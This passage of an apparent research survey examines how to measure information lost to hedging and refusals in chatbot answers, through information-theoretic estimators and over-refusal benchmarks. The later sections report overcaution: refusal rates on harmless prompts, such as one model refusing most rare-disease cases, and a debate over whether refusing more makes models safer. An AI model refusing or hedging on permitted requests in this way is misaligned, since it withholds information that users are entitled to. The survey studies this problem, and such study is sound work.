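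The evaluator should also record a model reader's whole distribution over the options, not just its top choice. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared ways of reading numerical ratings from 32,000 model answers. The probability-weighted average of the digits varied more than the most likely digit, which took only a few values, and it tracked the model's internal state more closely. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) offers a further check by comparing the prediction a model states with the one implied by how it continues a text. An ideal reader would give the same number both ways, so a mismatch means at least one of the numbers is a poor record of what the reader learned.

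### When the reader's probabilities are wrong

The averages in the table are true information gains only because the example assumed a calibrated reader, who is right 70% of the time when 70% sure. If the full answer were just as convincing but the option it favours were right only 80% of the time, the average gain would fall from 1.76 bits to 0.64, the same as for the cautious answer, and the measured loss would be zero.

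An evaluator who measured only how far the reader's beliefs moved would still report 1.76 bits. *GuessingGame* (2025) scores a model's questions this way, using the KL divergence between its beliefs before and after each reply. This method agrees on average with scoring against the correct answer when the reader is calibrated, but it counts unjustified changes in belief as information when the reader is too credulous.

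If the reader's starting probabilities are right, the score from the reader test splits into two parts:

average gain = I(U;Z) − average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the reader's.

The gain can therefore never exceed the mutual information, and equals it only if the reader is calibrated. In the 80% case, a reader who knew how reliable the answers were would gain 0.96 bits, and the actual reader gains about a third of a bit less because of overconfidence. The loss is the difference between two such gains, so it could be too high or too low depending on which version misleads the reader more.

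To separate the two parts, the evaluator can use a spare set of questions to measure how often the reader is right at each level of confidence, then replace the stated probabilities with those frequencies. The raw loss estimates what this reader loses in practice, while the corrected loss estimates what a reader would lose after learning how far to trust each version. A study of hedging should report both, because a caveat that only corrects the reader's confidence can reduce the raw loss without changing the corrected loss.

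Band and colleagues also define calibration as a relation between a model and a particular reader. They trained Llama 2 7B with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a reader of its text gave to the correct answer. The model became much better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy and was about as accurate. The improvement in calibration carried over to scientific and biomedical questions. This is good evidence that the score works on paragraphs of ordinary prose, although nobody appears to have used it to compare full and cautious answers.

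### Information that a limited reader can use

A calibrated reader may still miss much of what a text contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with coded messages intercepted from an enemy. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so they have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but they are worthless to anyone else.

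Let V be the set of methods that a reader can use to turn a text into probabilities. The uncertainty left for such a reader is the lowest average log loss that any method in V achieves:

H_V(U|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(U|Z)].

The usable information is the reduction from the uncertainty without the text:

I_V(Z→U) = H_V(U) − H_V(U|Z).

If V contains every possible method, this equals the mutual information. The arrow is there because a limited reader may find it easy to predict U from Z but hard to predict Z from U.

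The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because processing a message can make more of it usable. Decryption, for example, helps a real reader a great deal, though it adds nothing for an ideal one. Making an answer more cautious can have the same effect. Suppose the full answer gives the gap between doses as a prescriber's Latin abbreviation, and an editor replaces it with "several times a day" or "two or three times a day". A pharmacist loses 1 of the 2 bits. A patient who can't decode the abbreviation goes from 0 bits to 1, a loss of −1 bit, even though the editor used only the full answer. An estimate of the usable information lost therefore has to specify the reader.

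Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the text, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Real readers can't always ignore the text, so a misleading caveat can leave them worse off than before, and the reader test will then show a negative gain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single question can be negative even when the average is positive.

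Restricting the reader also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if log losses are bounded and V isn't too complex, the error in the estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A very flexible reader may fit chance patterns in the sample, while a very simple one may miss the connection between text and answer. If the evaluator trains a model to be the reader, the model should predict answers to questions it didn't see in training.

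### Using one text to predict another

Many requests have no short list of correct answers. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan wants many points, and multiple-choice questions would cover only a few of them. One alternative is to find a reference, a text that someone else wrote in reply to the same request, and measure how much the answer helps to predict that reference.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this with GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. Let A be the answer under test and Y the reference. Then

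GEM(A;Y) = log₂ P(Y|A) − log₂ P(Y),

where P is the probability that a language model gives to the reference, with or without the answer in its prompt. The model predicts Y one token at a time, so each logarithm is a sum over tokens. Averaged over many requests, this estimates the mutual information between answers and references. The loss from caution would be the average of log₂ P(Y|X) − log₂ P(Y|Z).

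Suppose the reference says "wait four hours", and the model gives "four" a probability of 25% with no answer in its prompt, 97% after the full answer and 50% after the vague one. That word adds 1.96 bits to the full answer's score and 1 bit to the vague one's. In effect, the method treats the language model as the reader and every word of the reference as a question. But many of those words reflect style or topic rather than anything the user wanted to know. GEM therefore has another model rewrite and summarise both texts in a standard style before scoring. A variant, GEM-S, also includes a synopsis of the task in the prompt, both with and without the answer, so that repeating the synopsis doesn't raise an answer's score. For chatbot answers, the user's request could serve as the synopsis.

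The researchers first tested GEM on about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. An instructor had graded the reviews A, B or C. GEM's scores had a rank correlation with the grades of 0.30 without the rewriting step and 0.43 with it, while GEM-S reached 0.48. GPT-4o, asked directly to rate the reviews, reached 0.54. The researchers then altered reviews of 300 conference papers and measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations.

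| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete every other sentence, then have a model fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review written from the paper's abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Add fixed, meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

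The second and third changes most resemble a cautious, general answer, because the text stays fluent and of normal length but has fewer specifics. GPT-4o detected the filled gaps at least as well as GEM did, but it rated reviews written from the abstract well above the real ones. This suggests that a direct rating could miss hedging that replaces detail with plausible generalities.

GEM needs references written by people who had their own points to make. The researchers warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference, it might unfairly get the best score. The danger is greater when measuring hedging, because references from a safety-trained model would probably omit the same details as the cautious answer, and the measurement would miss the loss.

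#### Comparing embeddings

Another approach needs no reference, only the full and shortened texts. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, developed it to evaluate summaries. They turn each source text T and summary S into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fit a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions to the embeddings and compute

Î(T;S) = ĥ(T) − ĥ(T|S),

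where ĥ is the estimated entropy of the source embeddings, first alone and then given the summary's embedding. With a full answer as the source and a cautious one as the summary, this estimates I(X;Z), everything that the two versions share, whether or not the user needs it.

Darrin and colleagues justify the measure with rate-distortion theory. If someone performs any task using the summary in place of the source, the error rate can't fall below the value that the task's rate-distortion function permits at I(T;S) bits. For a task with four equally likely outcomes, that function is

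R(D) = 2 − h(D) − D log₂ 3.

At 0.64 bits, at least 30% of the results must be wrong, and at 1.76 bits, at least 3%. The reader in the four-option example had exactly these error rates, so no reader could have done better with the same number of bits. Once two texts share more than 2 bits, however, the bound permits an error rate of zero and is no longer useful. Two related paragraphs usually share far more than 2 bits, but these may not include the 2 bits that matter for the task.

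To test COSMIC, the researchers ran classifiers on news articles and on summaries of them, and checked how often the labels agreed. Across summarising models, COSMIC's correlation with agreement was 0.63 for sentiment, 0.59 for detecting ChatGPT's writing, 0.58 for policy topic and 0.56 for emotion. BERTScore, an older measure that compares embeddings of individual words, did slightly better on all four. Against human ratings of summaries, COSMIC's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.54 for relevance and 0.53 for consistency with the source. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, reached 0.58 and 0.55. COSMIC's scores are close to ROUGE-1's and don't require a human-written summary, but they were computed on different data from the other measures' scores, so the comparison is rough.

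COSMIC's scale is a bigger problem for measuring a loss. On one set of news articles, a summariser trained on that kind of news scored 55.5, and one trained on scientific papers scored 44.4. A separate scoring model gave the second summariser's output only an 8% chance of containing the main ideas. Its summaries still got 80% of the first summariser's score, probably because they conveyed roughly what each article was about. A cautious answer that stays on topic could keep most of its score for the same reason. The choice of embedding model also affects the estimates considerably, so COSMIC is better suited to ranking systems than to measuring how many bits one of them removed.

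### How much depends on the estimator

GEM is one of many ways to estimate how much information two texts share. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe such methods by four choices: the measure of information, the formula for estimating it, the size of the pieces of text, and the way to get predictions from a model. They compare twelve combinations of these choices.

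Half of the combinations replace mutual information with a total-variation version, which is half the total difference between the probabilities of real pairs of texts and those of random pairs. It runs from 0 to 1 and isn't in bits. A model can estimate it by answering yes-or-no questions. In the statement-level version, which the study introduces, a model splits the reference into claims and judges which ones the answer supports. The score is the share of those claims the answer supports minus the share it supports from references on unrelated tasks, so generic remarks cancel out. This is close to counting the claims that remain in a cautious answer.

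The researchers tested how well the scores agreed with human ratings on four datasets. On seven datasets, they also ran 37 tests of whether removing information lowered the scores and 30 tests of whether changing a text without adding information raised them.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings: two sets of peer reviews | Summaries | Medical answers | Removals missed, of 37 | Manipulations rewarded, of 30 |
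|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Total variation, whole text | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, statement level | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |

The information measures correlated moderately with human ratings on peer reviews but poorly on medical answers, which are much closer to what a cautious chatbot writes. GPT-5-mini did little better on the medical answers. Human ratings also reflect more than information, so a low correlation doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, but it gives an evaluator no independent reason to trust the estimate.

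Two estimates of the same mutual information can correlate with human ratings in opposite directions. On the second set of peer reviews, GEM's correlation with the ratings was 0.48. A different formula, using the same model's token probabilities, had a correlation of −0.36, so it tended to assign less information to the reviews that people rated higher.

The count of rewarded manipulations can also mislead, because a method that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 tests. The whole-text method passed all 30 but missed 15 of the 37 removals, so it is robust partly because it is insensitive. The statement-level method has the best record on both manipulations and removals, which makes it the strongest candidate for checking whether hedging removes content, although it doesn't give a result in bits.

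One of the removal tests doesn't establish that the answers it treats as degraded are less informative than the originals. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer medical questions again from the question alone, and treated the new answers as degraded. GPT-5-mini rated them a full standard deviation higher than the originals, which the study counts as a failure. But a capable model's answers may be more informative than the ones they replaced.

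#### What happens to a hedged rewrite

The study also tests hedging directly. A model rewrote each text to make firm claims noncommittal while keeping the topics the same. For example, "the method is effective" might become "the method may have some merit".

All four language-model judges gave the hedged versions significantly higher scores on all five datasets in this test. On long answers to general questions, the increase ranged from 0.30 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini. On the first set of peer reviews, merely rephrasing the text raised three of the four judges' scores by 0.09 to 0.14, and the hedged rewrite raised them by 0.12 to 0.16. Most of that increase probably came from the model's polished prose, so the higher scores alone don't show that judges like hedging.

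GEM's score rose significantly on one of the five datasets, and the statement-level score on none. Neither score fell much, with changes ranging from −0.23 to +0.13 for GEM and from −0.19 to zero for the statement-level method. If weakening the claims removed useful information, these methods detected little of the loss. A model that gives yes-or-no judgments can still count a claim as present after "is effective" has become "may have some merit".

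### Too many bits for the sample

Estimates of the information shared by long texts also run into a statistical limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that promises, whatever the data, a figure that is almost certainly no higher than the true mutual information. They prove that with N pairs of texts, at least 50, such a method will almost never report more than

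2 ln N + 5 nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. With 1,000 pairs the limit is 27 bits.

The proof relies on the fact that a small sample can't distinguish a large pool of texts from an unlimited one. A thousand texts drawn from a pool of 150 million will rarely include the same one twice, so they look just like a thousand texts from an unlimited pool. A cautious estimate must hold for the smaller pool too, where the information can't exceed the pool's entropy, which is at most 27 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the sample size must therefore grow exponentially with the information being measured.

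McAllester and Stratos also tested several estimators on artificial data with known answers, using 128 pairs at each step of training. MINE and CPC are popular estimators built on lower bounds. Their own difference-of-entropies method estimates each entropy separately and subtracts one from the other, as GEM does.

| True mutual information (nats) | CPC | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
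| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

CPC estimates can't exceed ln 128, or 4.85 nats. If a full answer carried 106 nats and a cautious one 18, the estimated loss would be 0.03 nats when the true loss was 88. An evaluator can recognise this failure because both estimates are close to the limit and rise together when the batch gets larger.

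Subtracting entropies avoids the ceiling but loses the guarantee, since the estimate may be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos checked their method on pairs of related news articles, where it estimated 120 bits, and on the same articles paired at random, where it estimated −2.4 bits. The true value for random pairs is zero, so the second estimate was off by 2.4 bits. Anyone using GEM to measure hedging should run the same check by pairing answers with references from other requests. If the error is again 2.4 bits, a measured loss of 1 bit between two versions of an answer could easily be error.

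The limit hardly matters for the reader test, because identifying the correct option out of four takes at most 2 bits, and a few hundred questions are enough to estimate the average log loss reasonably well.

### Wording, length and fluent falsehoods

An estimator's score can depend on how an answer is written as well as on its content. In the 2026 study, GEM's scores for conference reviews rose by 0.07 standard deviations when a model rephrased and reorganised the reviews. The 2024 tests found no such increase, possibly because they used a milder rewrite. On one set of peer reviews, adding meaningless sentences raised GEM's scores by 0.06. These effects are small, but many of the effects an evaluator would want to measure are also small.

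Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an estimator's average error never exceeds ε for any rewritten text, a rewrite that adds no information can raise the average score by at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the measured loss from hedging can be wrong by up to 2ε, and nobody knows ε for real chatbot answers. An evaluator can roughly estimate ε by rephrasing full answers without adding caution, and by adding the same neutral sentences to both versions. Any loss in these trials comes from the estimator, so a loss from hedging should be clearly larger before anyone takes it seriously.

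False statements cause a different kind of error. A chatbot that always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly scores a full bit of mutual information, the same as one that is always right, because a reader who knew it was always wrong could reverse every answer. Practical estimators can also miss a reversal because they respond mainly to the topic. When a model reversed the overall verdict of peer reviews but kept their structure and vocabulary, the whole-text method's score fell by only 0.01 and 0.05 standard deviations on two of three datasets. On the third it fell by 0.21, compared with 0.39 for GEM and 0.84 for the statement-level method.

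This matters when a full answer contains confident mistakes that a cautious one leaves out. An estimator that counts those mistakes as information will report a loss even though the cautious answer left the reader better off. To check an estimator for this error, the evaluator can take correct answers and make two altered copies of each, one with the key fact deleted and the other with the fact changed, so that "four hours" becomes "two hours". The changed copy should score lower than the one with the deletion. It does in the reader test, because a reader left 97% sure of a wrong option scores −4.64 bits, while one who has learned nothing scores zero.

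## What over-refusal benchmarks measure and miss

Most research on excessive caution counts refusals instead of estimating how many bits of information are lost. Researchers send a model harmless requests and record what share it refuses. A judge, either a person or another language model, labels each reply as an answer or a refusal. The harmless requests have to look dangerous, because models rarely refuse ordinary ones. The benchmark also needs unsafe requests, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

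### XSTest and OR-Bench

The usual starting point is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a small hand-written set of 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word that also has a dangerous meaning, such as "coke". Others set violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime or request a fictional character's private details. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts, changing as little as possible, so a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person.

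People labelled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which mixes the two. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, regardless of its accuracy or relevance. "Several times a day" would therefore count as full compliance with a question about the gap between doses, although it conveys only half the information.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generates its test prompts automatically. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts. Across 32 models, refusal rates on the hard set ranged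 from 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1.

Newer models refuse much less. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) sent the prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models in August 2026 and counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in its own words. FalseReject is a newer and harder set.

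| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |

XSTest no longer separates these models. A score of 0.4% is one refusal in 250 prompts, and the models differ by at most seven refusals. Röttger and colleagues warned from the start that the test can only reveal weaknesses, so passing it doesn't establish a strength.

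The table also leaves out requests that a separate classifier stopped before the model could finish a reply. For Opus 5, these were another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which brings its total to 23.6% and moves it from the fewest refusals to the third most. The user doesn't get an answer in either case, so a measure of lost information should count both refusals and stopped requests.

### Conversations, graded answers and health questions

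People often explain what they are doing over several messages, and single-prompt benchmarks can't test how models handle this. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, and every prompt is harmless in its scenario. In one, the model translates sentences into German for a language learner, and the first sentence is a question about buying weapons on the dark web. According to human labels, DeepSeek-R1, the best of four models, fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, which implies about 51% for turns 6 to 20. Qwen2-VL fully complied with just under 40% over the first five turns and 27% over all twenty.

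Part of that decline may come from the test's design. The researchers supplied the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, the model received just the new prompt and up to four of its own latest replies. A model that can no longer tell that a question about buying weapons is part of a translation exercise has a good reason to refuse it.

Other benchmarks grade how much help a reply gives. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. A judge model rates each reply's helpfulness. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and any unsafe reply scores 0. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models, averaging 0.56, and the overall average was 0.42.

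On the ambiguous prompts, only about 2% of replies were refusals, yet the average score was 0.48. Roughly a third of the replies were unsafe and scored zero, which accounts for much of the shortfall. Where a model's replies to the harmless and ambiguous versions of a prompt were both safe, the ambiguous one scored only 0.04 lower. On harmless prompts, the judge's helpfulness ratings were also about a fifth of the scale lower than people's, at least for the one model whose replies people rated. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how much information caution removes.

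Uppaal and colleagues describe a similar benchmark for health, Health-ORSC-Bench, with grades that include safety education, a partial answer and a full answer. Refusals have also started to appear in ordinary medical tests. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the medical exam questions in MedQA and 99.4% of the rare-disease diagnosis cases in RareBench. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost nothing in either test. But Fable 5 refused only 0.5% of the 610 mental-health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). Even within medicine, one model's refusal rate can vary from near 0% to near 100%, depending on the questions.

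Caution can also distort an answer without any refusal. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), models checked cancer treatments, including 60 that evidence supported but that needed an oncologist's review. One GPT-4o set-up misclassified 59 of these, and another misclassified all 60. *OpenMTB-Audit* calls this "clinical over-refusal", although the models answered every time. The term is too broad because the count includes treatments that a model approved without asking for review, which is too little caution rather than too much.

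### Does refusing more make a model safer?

Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused toxic prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. They concluded that most models achieve safety by over-refusing. A May 2026 audit of 21 open models, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas), seems to contradict this. On OR-Bench, over-refusal on harmless prompts was nearly uncorrelated (r = −0.032) with harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts to which a model gave unsafe content.

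The studies measured different things. If a model responds to a toxic prompt with a safe answer, such as a correction of its premise, this counts against it in Cui and colleagues' refusal rate but not in the audit. The audit's result also depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still gave unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.40, so models that refused more tended to produce less unsafe content, though with 20 models this could be chance. The estimates of harmful compliance were also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.36 between two judge models, and noise of that kind pulls any correlation towards zero.

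Over-refusal still seems to be a poor guide to a model's safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models with instructions for a care robot and found a rank correlation of −0.10 between over-refusal and safety violations.

None of this shows that a single model can become less cautious without missing more unsafe requests. Models differ in how well they tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, an ability Gupta and Tanwisuth measured as d′. A model with a d′ of 2 that refuses 5% of harmless requests misses 36% of unsafe ones, meaning it fails to refuse them. If it becomes stricter and refuses 20% of harmless requests, it misses only 12% of unsafe ones. For a model with a d′ of 3, the same change reduces the misses from 9% to under 2%. Both models face a trade-off, yet the second at its lenient setting refuses fewer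 harmless requests and misses fewer unsafe ones than the first at its strict setting. A comparison across such models could therefore easily show no correlation between over-refusal and safety.

Evidence about one model has to come from changing that model. Röttger and colleagues did this by adding or removing a safety prompt.

| Model and prompt | Harmless questions refused, fully or partly | Unsafe questions answered in full |
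|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 1.6% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 29.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, safety prompt | 59.6% | 0% |

Mistral's results show a clear trade-off between refusing unsafe questions and answering harmless ones. For Llama 2, the prompt doubled refusals of harmless questions without preventing any full answers to unsafe ones, although it reduced partial refusals of unsafe questions from 2.5% to 0.5%. Nearly all of the extra caution on this test was avoidable. Cui and colleagues found that the trade-off also varies between models. With a safety prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts and 55 points more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20 and 10 points more.

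### When a refusal rate equals the information lost

Suppose a model either gives the full answer X or refuses, and whether it refuses has nothing to do with what the correct answer is. After a refusal, the reader's uncertainty about U is still H(U). After an answer, it is H(U|X). If the model refuses a share r of requests, the average uncertainty left is

H(U|Z) = r H(U) + (1 − r) H(U|X).

Subtracting both sides from H(U) gives

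I(U;Z) = (1 − r) I(U;X),

so the model loses exactly the fraction r of the information. A model that refuses 10% of requests loses 10%.

This treats every request as having the same amount at stake. For a mixture of requests, let b be the average number of bits that a full answer would give, and b_R the average for the requests the model refuses. Let k be the share of the available information that its other answers keep. The refusals then lose a share s = r × b_R / b of all the information, and incomplete answers lose a share 1 − k of what remains:

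share lost = s + (1 − s)(1 − k).

This equals r if refusals are independent of how many bits a full answer is worth, so that b_R = b, and every other answer is complete, so that k = 1. Otherwise the two are equal only if errors in opposite directions happen to cancel. The table shows results for a model that refuses 10% of requests when full answers are worth 2 bits on average.

| Average bits at stake in refused requests | Information kept in other answers | Share of information lost |
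|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 80% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 44% |

Yoon and colleagues found that safety training can make answers less helpful even where refusal rates match, which suggests that k is below 1 for some real models.

On MedQA, Fable 5 answered 82.6% of the questions and got 96.6% of those right, so it was right on 79.7% of the whole set. That figure equals (1 − r) × 96.6% by arithmetic, so the match doesn't show that the refusals were independent of anything. Estimating the loss requires guessing how Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused. It would probably have done well, since the three other models all answered most of them correctly. If it would have got every one right, refusing removed 17.9% of the correct answers it would otherwise have given, very close to the 17.4% refusal rate.

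But the refusals were very unevenly spread. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Step 1 questions, which test basic science, made up 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused and 45.1% of those it answered. This means it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. A student revising basic science would therefore lose far more than the overall rate suggests, and one revising clinical practice would lose far less.

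The formula also assumes that a refusal conveys no information, but a refusal can be a clue, as in the earlier bleach example. A reply that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative may also convey information. In both cases, the refusal rate overstates how much information is lost.

### Judge errors and unusual prompts

The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", but it counts some helpful replies as refusals and misses some real refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that it counted a helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with an apology. In Jordan's data, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all prompts, compared with 20.9% from the judge models. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judge models, because Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally.

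Judge models are better, but they can miss partial refusals, which matter most for information loss. When Llama 2 ran with its safety prompt, people labelled 21.6% of its replies to harmless XSTest questions as partial refusals, while GPT-4 labelled only 5.6% that way. Simple refusals are easier to judge, and the two judges in the May 2026 audit agreed almost perfectly on which models over-refused most (r = 0.99). Even a good judge can overstate the refusal rate when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 1% of prompts, and the judge catches 95% of refusals but mislabels 1% of answers as refusals, the measured rate is 1.9% and about half the counted refusals are mistakes.

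The labels also determine whether a benchmark counts hedging. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three categories: a direct answer, a direct refusal, and an indirect refusal that offers alternatives without answering. The vague paracetamol advice would probably pass as a direct answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five severity levels, the second of which covers hedging and missing key details. That scale would detect the vagueness, but a step from level 1 to level 2 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits.

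Benchmark prompts are unusual by design. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles them, and a model refuses 20% of those and nothing else. It scores 20% on the benchmark but refuses only 0.02% of all requests. For a security engineer whose questions all resemble the benchmark prompts, 20% is the better estimate of how often the model will refuse. To estimate the loss to all users from a benchmark score, we would also need to know how common such requests are and what is at stake in them, which the benchmarks don't tell us.

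Researchers also pick prompts because models fail on them. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selects prompts near the point where models switch from answering to refusing, and reports much higher refusal rates on them than on the pool they came from. Those rates help to compare models, but their level depends on how the prompts were selected. The same applies to tests in new formats, such as *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses spoken questions. Gemini 2.5 over-refused 66.2% of the time on average on that test.

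Selecting prompts that models refuse can also let in prompts they are right to refuse. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their safety vote could be harmful. If such prompts were ten times as likely as harmless ones to end up in the hard set, they would make up about 15% of it, and a model that refused nothing in the set would be too permissive.

### What refusal counts do better than bits

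An evaluator can count refusals without choosing a useful variable, finding a reference answer or modeling a reader. The prompts are public, a judge can label thousands of replies cheaply, and the method works on closed models. With about 1,300 prompts and a refusal rate of 20%, the sampling margin of error is only about 2 percentage points.

The results are also fairly repeatable. Cui and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, from 0 to 1, and Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on the hard set changed only from 87.4% to 85.5%. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and sent them to it four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals, or 22% to 35% under a looser rule for replies on which the judges disagreed. Results for individual prompts near the boundary are therefore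 unreliable, but a refusal rate over a thousand prompts should be much steadier.

The biggest advantage of over-refusal benchmarks is that their results are easy to understand and act on. A developer can read the refused prompts and see what went wrong, as Röttger and colleagues did when they traced many failures to single words such as "kill". The scores also make it easy to compare models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%.

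## Human ratings and side-by-side comparisons

A refusal count is the same for "leave at least four hours" and "several times a day", since neither is a refusal. A reader can see that the first is more helpful, so researchers who want to detect vagueness usually ask for ratings. The rater may be a person or another language model. In single-answer scoring, the rater scores one reply on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same request, in random order, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Raters might judge helpfulness, thoroughness, safety or overall preference, and a reply can do well on one and badly on another.

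### Turning win rates into a scale

Suppose people prefer the vague answer to a flat refusal 80% of the time, and the full answer to the vague one 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each kind of answer a strength w and assumes that

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If the refusal has a strength of 1, the vague answer must have a strength of 4, because 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. The full answer must have a strength of 12, because 12/(12 + 4) is 75%. The model predicts that the full answer beats the refusal 12 times in 13, or 92% of the time. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, 400 log₁₀ w for a strength of w, which puts the refusal at 0, the vague answer at 241 and the full answer at 432. If people preferred the full answer to the refusal only 80% of the time, no set of strengths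 would fit all three results, which would probably mean the raters were weighing more than one quality.

Elo ratings measure how reliably raters prefer one model's answers, which can be very different from how much more information those answers contain. Suppose a cautious model leaves the brand name out of every answer, and raters always notice and prefer the other model. The estimated gap is then infinite, even though most users didn't want the brand name. Another model refuses 10% of requests and otherwise gives the same answers as the model it is compared with. If ties count as half a win, it scores 45% and is only 35 points behind, even though one user in ten gets no answer. Asking raters to score both answers on a numerical scale preserves some information about the size of each difference.

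### Telling a model to hedge

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, used numerical scores of this kind to measure the effect of a hedging instruction. They asked models 40 general questions, such as how vaccines work or how to start investing, with and without the instruction. They then gave GPT-4o both replies and had it score each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

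The hedging instruction imitated a legal or compliance policy. It told the model to avoid definitive claims and to use words such as "may", "might" or "evidence suggests". It didn't limit length or detail, yet comprehensiveness fell by 26.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Added instruction | Llama: change in comprehensiveness | Llama: plain prompt wins | Qwen: change in comprehensiveness | Qwen: plain prompt wins |
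|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | 82% | −20.2% | 98% |
| No conversational opening | −17.6% | 92% | −40.4% | 100% |
| Hedging language | −26.4% | 95% | −26.8% | 100% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | 100% | −50.1% | 100% |

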